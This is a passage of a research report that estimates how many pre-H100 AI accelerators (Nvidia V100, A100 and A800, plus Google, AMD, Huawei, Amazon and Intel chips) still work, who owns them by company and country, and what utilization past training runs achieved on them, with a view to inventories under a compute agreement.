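The number of working chips can be estimated as:

working chips = chips shipped × (1 − annual breakage rate)^years × (1 − share destroyed)

The shipment estimates by year imply an average age of about 7.8 years for V100s and 4.8 years for A100s and A800s at the end of 2026. The low column below combines low shipments with high losses, and the high column does the reverse.

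| Input or result | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100s shipped | 0.37 million | 0.62 million | 1.0 million | Estimated from revenue |
| A100s and A800s shipped | 1.17 million | 1.68 million | 2.35 million | Estimated from revenue |
| Breakage per year | 4% | 2% | 0.4% | Low: measured on Titan; high: measured on Delta; middle: assumed |
| V100s destroyed | 60% | 30% | 10% | Assumed |
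| A100s and A800s destroyed | 15% | 5% | 0% | Assumed |
| **V100s still working** | 0.11 million | 0.37 million | 0.87 million | Calculated |
| **A100s and A800s still working** | 0.82 million | 1.45 million | 2.3 million | Calculated |
| **Both, in H100-equivalents (16-bit)** | 270,000 | 500,000 | 840,000 | Calculated |

In the middle case, 2% breakage a year leaves 91% of the A100s after 4.8 years. Subtracting the 5% that owners destroyed leaves 86% of the 1.68 million shipped, or about 1.45 million. Together, breakage and destruction remove an average of about 3% of A100s and 6% of V100s a year. In the low case, they remove about 7% of A100s and 15% of V100s a year.

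The middle breakage rate is close to the loss rate in Titan's coolest positions. It is several times Delta's rate, to allow for older chips and heavier use. It may be too high for V100s, because the formula applies it to every year since shipment, including any years in storage, when chips don't wear out as they do when running.

The destruction shares are not based on measurements. The A100 shares are small because owners have had little reason to scrap chips they can still rent out. For the V100, destruction affects the estimate of working chips more than breakage does. With the middle shipment estimate and 2% breakage, raising the destroyed share from 10% to 60% cuts the estimated number of working V100s from about 480,000 to 210,000.

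This has little effect on the total, because V100s supply only about 47,000 of the 500,000 H100-equivalents in the middle case. Uncertainty about shipments affects the total more than uncertainty about losses. Varying only the loss rates from the middle case gives a range of 390,000 to 590,000 H100-equivalents, while varying only shipments gives 350,000 to 710,000.

Fewer chips are in service than still work. The gap is probably small for A100s, given Amazon's and CoreWeave's accounts, but it could be large for V100s. If half of the working V100s in the middle case were idle, about 185,000 would still be running, and the computing power in service would fall by about 23,000 H100-equivalents, or 5%.

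## Inventories and disclosures: who holds the remaining chips

In the middle estimate, about 1.45 million A100s and A800s and 370,000 V100s still work. Public records give an owner and a count for roughly 100,000 of the A100s and 30,000 of the V100s, or 7–8% of each. Most of the chips in these records are in public supercomputers or at companies that publicized a cluster. Large technology companies probably own about half of the surviving A100s, but few publish a count. There are estimates of China's national purchases, but very few figures for individual owners there.

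### Counting chips from a supercomputer ranking

The longest list of owners comes from TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. It gives each machine's chip type and number of cores, which is enough to calculate the number of accelerators. TOP500 counts an A100 as 108 cores and a V100 as 80, the number of processing units on each chip. Each server in Perlmutter, a US Department of Energy machine in California, has 64 CPU cores and four A100s, or 64 + 4 × 108 = 496 cores. Perlmutter has 888,832 cores, so it has 1,792 servers and 7,168 A100s, which matches its operator's figure.

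For the 300 fastest machines on the June 2026 TOP500 list, this method gives about 67,000 A100s in 40 machines and 30,000 V100s in a dozen. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), 62 of the 500 systems use chips of the A100's generation, so another 22 rank below 300. The A100 machines at ranks 301 and 303 have 320 and 300 chips. If the 22 machines are all about that size, they would add about 7,000 chips.

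Some of these counts are too low, because an owner may run the speed test on only part of a machine. Berzelius, a Swedish academic machine, has 752 A100s, but its listed core count corresponds to only 480. Entries can also be out of date, since owners don't have to repeat the test. TOP500's November 2026 list has only 27 new systems, so few of the June machines have left the ranking.

State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), the October update of Air Street Press's index, includes owners missing from the TOP500 ranking, above all Meta. Its A100 entries total 43,784. Although it draws on TOP500, it leaves out several large machines, including Germany's JUWELS Booster and Nvidia's Selene. Combining the two sources without double counting gives about 94,000 A100s. Adding those held by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer brings the total to about 104,000.

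The table shows the main holdings of each type of owner. The figures for China come from ChinaTalk's estimate of national purchases and from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Type | Owner or machine | Chip | Count | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and internet companies | Microsoft, five clusters | A100 | 7,360 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
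| | Yandex (Russia), three clusters | A100 | 3,704 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
| | Kakao (South Korea), two clusters | A100 | 3,040 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
| | Naver (South Korea) | A100 | 2,240 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
| AI developers | Meta, Research SuperCluster | A100 | 16,000 | October 2026 | State of AI Report |
| | High-Flyer, parent of DeepSeek (China) | A100 | over 10,000 | mid-2022 | CSIS |
| | Aleph Alpha (Germany) | A100 | 512 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
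| Chipmaker | Nvidia, Selene and Cambridge-1 | A100 | 5,120 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
| Public supercomputers | Leonardo (Italy) | A100 | 13,824 | October 2026 | State of AI Report |
| | Perlmutter (US) | A100 | 7,168 | October 2026 | State of AI Report |
| | JUWELS Booster (Germany) | A100 | 3,744 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
| | Polaris (US) | A100 | 2,240 | October 2026 | State of AI Report |
| | Taiwania 2 (Taiwan) | V100 | 2,016 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
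| Universities | AiMOS, Rensselaer (US) | V100 | 1,500 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
| | Berzelius, Linköping (Sweden) | A100 | 752 | October 2026 | State of AI Report |
| | Delta, Illinois (US) | A100 | 440 | October 2026 | State of AI Report |
| Oil companies | Saudi Aramco | V100 | 7,912 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
| | Eni (Italy) | V100 | 7,280 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
| | Total (France) | V100 | 3,384 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
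| | Petrobras (Brazil) | A100 | 2,720 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
| | Petrobras (Brazil) | V100 | 2,176 | June 2026 | TOP500 |
| China, all legal buyers | Mostly unnamed | A100 | about 198,000 | bought by October 2022 | ChinaTalk |
| | Mostly unnamed | A800 | about 121,000 | bought by October 2023 | ChinaTalk |
| Small private owners | Unnamed | All | unknown | | |

### Public machines and what happens when they close

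Leonardo, Perlmutter, JUWELS Booster and Polaris together hold 27,000 A100s, and all four were still in the TOP500 ranking in June 2026. The two largest American V100 machines are no longer in it. Summit, at Oak Ridge, had about 27,700 V100s. Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 17,280 and ranked 23rd in November 2025, but it was missing from the June 2026 list. Faster new machines could not have pushed it from 23rd place out of the top 500 in seven months, so the laboratory must have withdrawn it.

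Summit and Sierra together had about 45,000 V100s, more than all the V100s left in the top 300. They were probably the best-documented V100s in the world, but the public record ends when a machine closes, and TOP500 doesn't track its parts after it leaves the ranking. The chips could be scrap, spares in a warehouse, or working cards at another laboratory or company. Even if all of them still work, they are equivalent to only 5,700 H100s.

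Many more A100s could drop out of the record in the same way. State of AI Report describes the A100's generation as one with no new builds and several fleets being phased out. Perlmutter's operator is installing an early-access system for its next machine, Doudna, and Argonne National Laboratory, which runs Polaris, plans two systems with 110,000 Blackwell chips in total. Leonardo's operator in Italy has so far kept its A100s, which still ranked 12th in June 2026, and added 1,328 H100s in an upgrade inaugurated that month. This favors an early inventory under an agreement, because a laboratory can easily declare chips in its racks but may struggle to account for chips it sold three years earlier.

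### Companies

Meta's 16,000 A100s are the largest single holding with a public count. The State of AI Report still lists them as deployed in October 2026, but its source is a Meta blog post rather than a recent inventory, so the entry is weak evidence that all 16,000 are still running. Meta has since built two clusters with a total of 49,152 H100s, so the A100 cluster accounts for about a tenth of the three clusters' combined computing power.

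The ranking includes only some of the cloud companies' chips. Microsoft's five listed clusters, with 1,312 or 2,112 A100s each, are the parts of its cloud that it chose to test. Amazon doesn't disclose how many A100 servers it has. Air Street Press doesn't guess at undisclosed numbers, so its totals are reliable but far too low to serve as a census.

Sales data give a rough idea of what is missing. Epoch AI used Nvidia's filings and its biggest customers' capital spending to estimate each customer's share of Nvidia's chip sales from early 2022 to mid-2024. Its ranges for four large American technology companies add up to 31–64% of sales, with a midpoint of about 47%. If the four bought the same share of A100s, they would have about 680,000 in working order, with a range of 440,000 to 930,000.

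That is an extrapolation from a period when most of the spending was on H100s. Only $15 billion of the $111 billion in data-center revenue that Epoch analyzed came in 2022, when the A100 dominated. Resellers such as Supermicro also obscure who received the chips. Still, Nvidia said that large cloud providers accounted for 45% of its data-center revenue in mid-2024, which suggests a similar level of concentration.

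Four oil companies, which use supercomputers to process seismic surveys, hold about two-thirds of the V100s that remain in the top 300 of the ranking. Eni has since installed two much faster machines with AMD chips, the newer of which entered the ranking in June 2026, so its 7,280 V100s are likely candidates for retirement. A search for old chips under an agreement would miss the oil companies if it covered only AI companies and cloud providers.

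Even the public TOP500 ranking leaves some owners anonymous. It lists the owner of a Japanese machine with 624 A100s only as "Research Institute" and the owner of a South Korean machine with 480 A100s only as "Government".

### China

No Chinese machine among the top 300 uses Nvidia chips. Epoch AI collects data on Chinese clusters but keeps it private to protect its sources. Public estimates for China therefore start from chip sales.

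ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before the United States restricted exports in October 2022, and about 121,000 A800s in the following year. Together, these chips are equivalent to about 100,500 H100s. The A800 figure is firmer because Nvidia made that chip only for China. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, and ChinaTalk calls its breakdown of those sales by country imprecise.

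The A100 figure could be far off. ChinaTalk estimates China's total legal purchases of foreign AI chips at 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000, and attributes most of the range to uncertainty about A100s. The upper end is 110,000 H100-equivalents above the central estimate, or about 350,000 A100s. If A100s accounted for only half of that gap, China would have bought nearly twice as many A100s as the central A100 estimate.

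Nvidia was able to make the A800 by altering finished A100 chips. According to CSIS's industry sources, it blew fuses on the chips to slow their interconnect below the legal limit without changing their arithmetic speed. American officials had expected a new chip for China to take years. By December 2022 they knew that A800 sales were defeating the purpose of the controls, but they did not close the gap until October 2023.

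V100s remained legal to sell to China, and CSIS reports that the officials who designed the 2022 controls expected them to be the best chips Chinese customers could still buy. There is no public estimate of China's V100s comparable to ChinaTalk's A100 figure, which is about a sixth of all the A100s Nvidia had shipped by October 2022. If China also bought a sixth of the V100s, it bought about 100,000, of which about 60,000 still work. Those would add under 8,000 H100-equivalents.

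Among Chinese owners, the fund High-Flyer has the best-documented holdings. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that the fund had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centers. Only four other Chinese companies, all major technology firms, had as many at the time. The five therefore held at least 50,000 A100s, a quarter of ChinaTalk's figure for the country. High-Flyer seems to have kept its chips. In early 2025 the consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that the fund and DeepSeek had at least 10,000 A100s, along with 50,000 newer chips.

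ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, including about 1 million that Chinese customers rent abroad. A100s and A800s make up 3.6% of the total, or 5.5% of the computing power inside the country. These figures don't subtract chips that have burned out. If China's chips fail at the middle loss rates for the world fleet, about 275,000 of its A100s and A800s still work, roughly a fifth of the surviving chips of these two types worldwide. Together they equal 87,000 H100s.

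### How much smuggling involves chips this old

Smuggling moves chips between countries without changing the world total, since Nvidia has already counted the sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Very little of that total comes from A100s.

Epoch built the estimate partly from a table of indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips. Only three of the cases involve A100s alone: 400 in a US prosecution, 60 handled by a merchant in Shenzhen, and 6 carried by a student. These 466 chips are 0.3% of the chips in the table and a much smaller share of their total computing power.

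Reported cases probably underrepresent old chips, because small shipments attract less attention than billion-dollar schemes. Epoch's model allows for more, with an estimated 169,000 chips smuggled in 2024, about 83% of them from the H100's generation. If all the rest were A100s, that would be 29,000 chips, or 9,000 H100-equivalents. An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, has a smaller total of 136,000 chips but a lower H100-generation share, about 67%. Under the same assumption, the rest would be 45,000 A100s, or 14,000 H100-equivalents.

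Epoch assumes that the chips smuggled in 2025 were split roughly evenly between the H100 and Blackwell generations, with few or no A100s. Old chips therefore make up about 1–2% of the smuggled computing power in its central estimate. If A100s made up the same 17% share at the upper end of its 2024 range, there would be 75,000 of them, still well below China's legal purchases.

Smugglers had little reason to bring A100s into China while it could buy A800s and H800s legally. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that large-scale smuggling had almost no market during that period. Since 2024, smugglers have earned more from an H100 than from an A100 for the same legal risk. The main uncertainty about China's old chips is therefore how many it bought legally before October 2022.

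### Universities and small owners

The ranking leaves out small machines. A system needed 2.66 petaflop/s (2.66 × 10^15 operations per second in the ranking's test) to enter the June list. Judging by the machines on the list, reaching that speed takes at least 170 A100s or about 430 V100s. A university department with a few dozen chips is far below the cut-off.

Research papers provide indirect evidence of these users. Mentions of the V100 have fallen by a third, but about 15,300 papers for 2026 mention the A100, over 50% more than the 9,823 for the H100 and H200 together. Yet the clusters in Air Street Press's index contained eleven times as many chips of the H100's generation as A100s. A possible explanation is that many research groups each hold a few A100s, while a few companies that publish little hold most of the newer chips.

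The paper count doesn't show how many chips universities own. An experiment on one A100 counts the same as one on a thousand, and many authors rent their chips from a cloud company. Others use AI models over the internet and never learn which chips those models run on. The count also leaves out papers that don't name their hardware.

### How much of the fleet has a known owner

Public records name the owners of about 7% of the surviving A100s and A800s in the middle case. The share would be 12% if only 820,000 of these chips survive and 4% if 2.3 million do. The middle-case share for V100s is about 8%. Epoch's discontinued cluster database covered about 12% of A100s, so a more thorough search of public sources would find more chips, but probably not several times more.

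Meta, High-Flyer, Microsoft, Nvidia and the operators of Leonardo and Perlmutter hold almost 60% of the named A100s. Ownership of all 1.45 million A100s may also be concentrated, if four American companies own about 680,000 of them. Another 275,000 or so are in China. Subtracting these and the named chips that belong to other owners leaves about 430,000 A100s, or 30% of the total, whose owners cannot even be inferred. They are equivalent to about 136,000 H100s.

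Very small owners are unlikely to hold all 430,000 of these chips. If every chip were in a machine too small for the ranking, there would be at least 2,500 such machines. Many of the chips probably belong to medium-sized cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has no A100s listed in the top 300. Inspectors could find companies of that size through customers, lenders and tax records more easily than they could find hobbyists.

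Newer chips are easier to trace than older ones. Epoch traced 78% of 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company and found the facilities housing 15% (cited in Koopmanschap and Barten 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). About half of A100s and A800s can be attributed to a company or institution, but most of that share is based on assuming that the big buyers' share was the same for A100s as for H100s. No similar breakdown by owner exists for V100s, because Epoch's begins in 2022.

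The next table groups the named chips by country, using the top 300 machines, the State of AI Report and High-Flyer's holding. It leaves out the inferred holdings of the big technology companies and of other Chinese buyers.

| Country | Named A100s | Named V100s | H100-equivalents (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39,000 | 3,900 | 12,800 |
| Italy | 13,800 | 7,300 | 5,300 |
| China | 10,000 | 0 | 3,200 |
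| South Korea | 9,600 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Germany | 7,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Russia | 4,500 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Brazil | 2,700 | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| Japan | 2,600 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 7,900 | 1,000 |

All nine countries have enough chips with known owners to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which takes about 1,000 A100s. So do France, India and the Netherlands, if the owners in each country could pool their machines. In Russia, Yandex alone has enough. A 10^26 FLOP run of the same length would need about 100,000 A100s. Probably only the United States and China have that many, although some of the 430,000 chips without a known owner could raise another country's total to that level.

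Chips may also be outside their owner's home country. One of Microsoft's five A100 clusters is in the Netherlands, so an agreement would have to settle whether the Dutch or the American government declares it.

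## Older accelerators from makers other than Nvidia

Older data-center accelerators from Google, AMD, Huawei, Amazon and Intel could also form part of a reserve. Measured by 16-bit processing rate, those with usable estimates add about 150,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents to the roughly 500,000 in surviving Nvidia V100s, A100s and A800s. Huawei's Ascend 910B would add about 209,000 more. It is a borderline case because it is about as fast as an A100, but Huawei shipped most of these chips after the H100 came out.

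Most of the counts come from Epoch AI's sales series, which starts at the end of October 2022 for Google and in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The series does not cover several older chip families.

| Chip | 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Estimated units | H100-equivalents (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v2 | 46 | 16 | no estimate | unknown |
| Google TPU v3 | 123 | 32 | no estimate | unknown |
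| Google TPU v4 | 275 | 32 | 263,000 (from October 31, 2022) | 73,000 |
| AMD MI100 | 185 | 32 | no estimate | unknown |
| AMD MI250X | 383 | 128 | 95,000 (2024 sales plus two supercomputers) | 37,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 256 | 32 | no estimate | unknown |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 64 | 600,000 (2024–2025) | 209,000 |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 190 | 32 | 200,000 to 1 million (2024) | 38,000–192,000 |
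| Intel Gaudi 1 | no settled figure | 32 | no estimate | unknown |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 432 | 96 | no estimate | unknown |

The rates for the TPU v4, MI250X and Trainium1 follow from Epoch's factors for converting chips to H100-equivalents, and the 910B range is also Epoch's. The other rates and most of the memory sizes are commonly quoted figures. On Epoch's 8-bit scale, each TPU v4 and MI250X is worth half as much as in the table.

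Epoch's data for some makers begin only in 2024, which leaves out an unknown number of older chips. Epoch says these makers accounted for less than 10% of production as of early 2024, and a smaller share before then. According to its data, Nvidia and Google shipped about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2022 and 2023, so the other makers would have shipped fewer than 180,000. That limit is rough, since those makers account for about a quarter of the computing power shipped in the first quarter of 2024 in Epoch's own table.

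### Google's TPUs

Google designs its TPUs for its own data centers, and the chip company Broadcom turns the designs into finished chips. To estimate the number of TPUs, Epoch AI divides its estimate of what Google paid Broadcom by a modeled price per chip, about $3,400 for a TPU v4. The median estimate is 263,000 v4s, and adding up the quarterly 5th and 95th percentiles gives a range of 174,000 to 364,000. The split between TPU generations relies heavily on conversations with industry experts. An earlier version of the estimates included TPU v3s in 2022, but Epoch AI removed them in January 2026 after concluding that Google switches to each new generation faster than previously modeled.

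Google was using v4s well before the series begins. It announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022, and the usual figures for the training run are 6,144 TPU v4 chips and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If Google received as many v4s before the end of October 2022 as after it, the v4 total would be about 146,000 H100-equivalents. Running PaLM takes far less hardware than training it. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports generating text with the model on 64 v4 chips.

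The best-documented training run on the TPU v3 is that of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that the run took 920 hours on 4,096 chips in late 2020 and used 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 46 TFLOP/s per chip, or 38% of the rated speed. However, about a quarter of this arithmetic repeated earlier calculations. The model and the data structures used to train it took up 2.5 TiB, while each of a chip's two cores had only 16 GiB of memory, so the chips discarded intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. Excluding the repeated work, the run used about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP and achieved about 28% of the rated speed.

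Recalculation took 17% of the chips' time. Another 9% went to pipelining, in which groups of chips each handle some of the model's layers and sometimes wait for one another. Google needed pipelining only between its "pods" of 1,024 chips. Inside a pod, the TPUs' fast direct links kept the overhead of dividing up the work to about 10%. A TPU v3 taken out of its pod would lose those links, so it would probably be worth much less to a new owner than its rated speed suggests.

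A definition of old chips based on launch date also excludes Google's next chip, the TPU v5e. Google introduced it in 2023, a year after the H100, but it has a fifth of the H100's speed and is slower than an A100. Epoch's series includes about 2.4 million of them, with the combined computing power of 468,000 H100s, nearly as much as all the surviving Nvidia chips from before the H100. Epoch describes the v5e as an inference chip, but Google has run a training test on more than 50,000 of them at 45% utilization.

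All these TPUs should be easy to trace. Epoch AI (2026) attributes every TPU made through 2025 to Google, because Broadcom was still only planning to sell the chips to outside customers such as Anthropic. Inspectors could therefore ask Google for a declaration and compare it with Broadcom's delivery records. Google's older TPUs also matter little compared with its newer ones. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs.

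### AMD's MI250X and the Frontier experiments

The largest known group of MI250X chips is in Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Each MI250X card contains two processors with 64 GB of memory each, and software treats them as separate GPUs. Papers on Frontier often count each processor as a GPU, so a run on "3,072 GPUs" used 1,536 cards. The counts below are in whole cards.

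Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, measured how fast Frontier could train models of three sizes. Utilization was 38% for a model with 22 billion parameters, 36% for 175 billion and 32% for 1 trillion. The speed per card stayed the same when they expanded the trillion-parameter test from 512 to 1,536 cards. These were speed tests and did not produce a finished model. The first trillion-parameter test lasted only ten training steps.

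A later experiment, reported in *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025), used far more of the machine. Utilization was 41% on 256 cards and 36% on 4,096, but fell to 22% on 16,384 as communication between the cards took up more of the time. The total speed at that scale was still 1.38 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or more than four times the usual figure for PaLM. A real run would be slower because it would lose time to hardware failures, which the results leave out because Singh and colleagues also timed only ten steps.

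In the same experiments, the software sustained 620 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 4,096 A100s in Perlmutter and 571 × 10^15 on 4,096 MI250X cards. The MI250X was therefore 8% slower in this test, although its rated speed is 23% higher than the A100's. The comparison is not exact because the models were of different sizes.

Part of the shortfall comes from the chip or its mathematical software rather than from the network. When Singh and colleagues timed simple matrix multiplications on a single processor, the A100 reached 90% of its rated speed and half an MI250X reached only 65%. Efficiency also drops at very large scale on Nvidia chips. The same training software reached 23% of rated speed on 6,144 H100s in Alps, a Swiss supercomputer.

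Frontier's network is a further limit. Dash and colleagues report that data moves between servers at 25 GB/s in each direction, compared with 200 GB/s between the two halves of a card. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes a way to divide a model so that less data crosses the slow links. In tests on up to 192 cards, the technique raised the speed per processor by up to 71% over an existing bandwidth-saving method.

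Even with good software, Frontier would take years to complete a training run as large as those of recent leading models. Dash and colleagues estimate that training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would require 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, using the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. At the highest speed Singh and colleagues measured, this run would take 2.8 years.

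Epoch's series lists about 45,000 AMD MI250X cards sold in 2024, but AMD launched the card in November 2021, and its biggest early deliveries went to supercomputers. According to public descriptions, Frontier has about 38,000 cards and LUMI, in Finland, has about 12,000. Adding these to the 2024 sales gives the 95,000 in the table. The first of the two AMD machines that the Italian oil company Eni installed has about 14,000 cards, which are probably already included in the 2024 sales. Together, the three machines account for about two-thirds of the total. There is no comparable count for the MI100, the data-center chip that AMD launched in 2020.

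### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei trained several large models on the first Ascend 910, which it launched in 2019. *PanGu-α* (2021) describes a family of Chinese language models with up to 200 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 of the chips. *PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 1.085 trillion parameters, trained on only 512 chips in about 100 days.

The second run was smaller than its parameter count suggests. PanGu-Σ is a sparse model, so each token passes through only a small part of it. Its layers have the same dimensions as those of a 13-billion-parameter model, so about 13 billion parameters are active for each token. Ren and colleagues trained it on 329 billion tokens, which at six operations per active parameter per token comes to about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Gopher has about a quarter as many total parameters but took 18 times as much computing to train.

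Memory was the main difficulty. Ren and colleagues estimated that training a model this large in the ordinary way would take more than 1,000 Ascend 910s or 32 GB V100s. They managed with 512 by moving some of the training data structures to the servers' main memory, which is much slower to access. Training was unacceptably slow at first. After they changed the system to update only the parts of the model in use at each step, it ran 6.3 times as fast as a standard sparse model of the same size.

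The chips still used only about 4% of their arithmetic capacity, based on the system's measured speed of 69,905 tokens per second. At that speed, the whole run should have taken 54 days, so the chips must have been slower or idle for much of the 100 days. PanGu-Σ shows that a small cluster of old chips can hold a very large model, but it is weak evidence that such a cluster can complete a training run that uses a large amount of computing.

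No public count of the first Ascend 910 exists. Epoch covers Huawei only from 2024 and thinks the vast majority of Ascend chips are less than two years old. It combines several analysts' figures to estimate 400,000 910B chips for 2024 and 200,000 for 2025. The analysts' own estimates range from 200,000 to 450,000 for 2024 and from 152,000 to 350,000 for 2025. The low estimates for the two years add up to 122,000 H100-equivalents, and the high ones to 278,000.

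### Amazon, Intel and smaller makers

Amazon's older chips are the least certain entry in the table. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million chips of its own design in 2024. Epoch AI subtracts about 300,000 newer Trainium2 chips from that figure, leaving about 1 million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips. A production chart from SemiAnalysis implies only about 200,000. Epoch's sales table uses the higher figure and treats every chip as a Trainium1, although the first Inferentia chips, built to run models rather than train them, were slower.

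Amazon's older chips also have no record of training a model comparable to Gopher or PaLM. Anthropic is the largest user of Trainium2, but Epoch knows of no report that Anthropic used any earlier Amazon chip. Amazon owns all of these chips, so a single declaration could cover them, as with Google's TPUs.

Intel's chips would probably add little. The company missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for all generations of Gaudi, and some of the chips it sold that year were probably the newer Gaudi 3. Even $500 million worth of Gaudi 2s at $8,000 each, the low end of the price range that Epoch assumes for the MI250X, would be about 62,000 chips, or 27,000 H100-equivalents.

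There are no reliable counts of chips from several other makers. Graphcore, a British company that the Japanese investor SoftBank bought in 2024, never published how many of its chips were in use. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, but little is known about how many it has shipped. In China, Cambricon sold about 135,000 of its Siyuan 590 chips in 2024 and 2025, equal to 35,000–47,000 H100s depending on the number format. The 590 came out in 2023, so like the 910B it is newer than the H100, and Epoch considers the number of earlier Cambricon chips negligible. Epoch believes that chips from all the makers missing from its series provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. That limit is too loose to help here, because 10% would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, four times the computing power of the surviving Nvidia chips from before the H100.

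### Software

Old Nvidia chips can run a large body of existing training code, most of which needs changes before it will run on other makers' chips. When Dash and colleagues moved a standard training program to Frontier, they had to translate code written for Nvidia's CUDA platform, turn off a feature that compiled parts of the program as it ran, and get AMD's help with replacements for some of Nvidia's libraries. Singh and colleagues found that one type of matrix multiplication ran at only 6% of the MI250X's rated speed with the default settings, and they made it nearly eight times faster by reordering the data. They also had to switch to different model code on Frontier because training with the first code was unstable.

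Ren and colleagues used Huawei's own training framework, compiler tools and communication software, and Gopher's developers used Google's. Both were well-staffed teams working on a current machine. A later owner might have to do such work without the maker's help. If a maker stops supporting a chip, the last working version of the software will usually still run, as it does on the V100, but the owner must adapt new models to that version.

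Intel's Gaudi chips look most at risk of losing software support. In mid-2025 Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory, which gives it little reason to keep improving software for the first two generations. Similarly, support for Graphcore's older chips depends on what SoftBank decides to maintain. A count of working chips from these two companies may therefore overstate how many could be used for a large new model.

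### Which countries the additional chips matter for

Counting these chips changes China's total the most. Its surviving A100s and A800s equal about 87,000 H100s, and Huawei's Ascend 910B would add another 209,000, more than tripling the total. Even analysts' lowest figures for the 910B would more than double it. An agreement that listed only Nvidia's older chips would miss most of China's computing power in this class. Epoch attributes all Ascend chips to Chinese customers but does not divide them by owner.

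American owners hold more non-Nvidia chips from before the H100 than anyone else. The TPU v4s, Amazon's older chips and Frontier's MI250X cards total between 126,000 and 280,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 215,000 for the A100s that four large American companies probably own. But only three owners hold these non-Nvidia chips, and two of them, Google and Amazon, have far more computing power in newer chips. Some of Google's and Amazon's older chips are probably in data centers abroad, where the host country might have to declare them.

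In Europe, these chips add little computing power in absolute terms but a lot for the countries concerned. Eni's first AMD machine is equal to about 5,400 H100s. Italy's V100s and A100s with known owners are equal to 5,300, so including the Eni machine doubles the total. LUMI's cards are equal to about 4,600 H100s. At the speed measured on Frontier, a third of them could complete about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so LUMI alone could matter under an agreement with a low limit on training runs.

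## Records of training runs on V100s and A100s, 2020 to 2023

Estimates of what an old cluster could do, such as the one for LUMI, depend on an assumed level of utilization. Records of past training runs show the utilization developers achieved on V100s and A100s. These records are better evidence than short speed tests because a real run has to continue through weeks of hardware failures and still produce a working model.

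The table covers seven language models. Except for GPT-4, total FLOP follows the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and utilization excludes arithmetic that the chips repeated to save memory. The days are computing time, which can be much shorter than a run's calendar time.

| Model | Released | Chips | Days of computing | Total FLOP | Utilization | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
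| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | about 10,000 V100s | 15 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 20% | Chip type, total FLOP |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (Nvidia and Microsoft) | 2021 | up to 3,360 A100s | about 35 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 27% | Chips, speed |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 2022 | 992 A100s | 34 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 35% | Chips, speed, total FLOP, logbook |
| LLaMA 65B (Meta) | 2023 | 2,048 A100s | 21 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 47% | Chips, speed, duration |
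| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 2023 | probably 2,048 A100s | 35 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 43% | Chip-hours |
| Falcon 180B (Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi) | 2023 | up to 4,096 A100s | about 71 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 48% | Chips, chip-hours, total FLOP |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | about 25,000 A100s | 90–100 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 31–35% | None of these figures |

### Published figures and outside estimates

GPT-3 is the only model in the table that was trained on V100s. OpenAI published the total FLOP but not the number of chips or the duration. The usual figures, 10,000 V100s and 14.8 days, come from a 2021 study of carbon emissions by researchers at Google and Berkeley, which also gives a speed of 24.6 TFLOP/s per chip. The chip count could be wrong without affecting the utilization, which depends only on the speed per chip. If OpenAI used 5,000 chips at that speed, the run took twice as long.

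A V100 running at 24.6 TFLOP/s did about a sixth as much useful work as each A100 in the LLaMA run, although its rated speed is 40% of the A100's. Training software improved a good deal between 2020 and 2023, so the gap is not all due to the chip.

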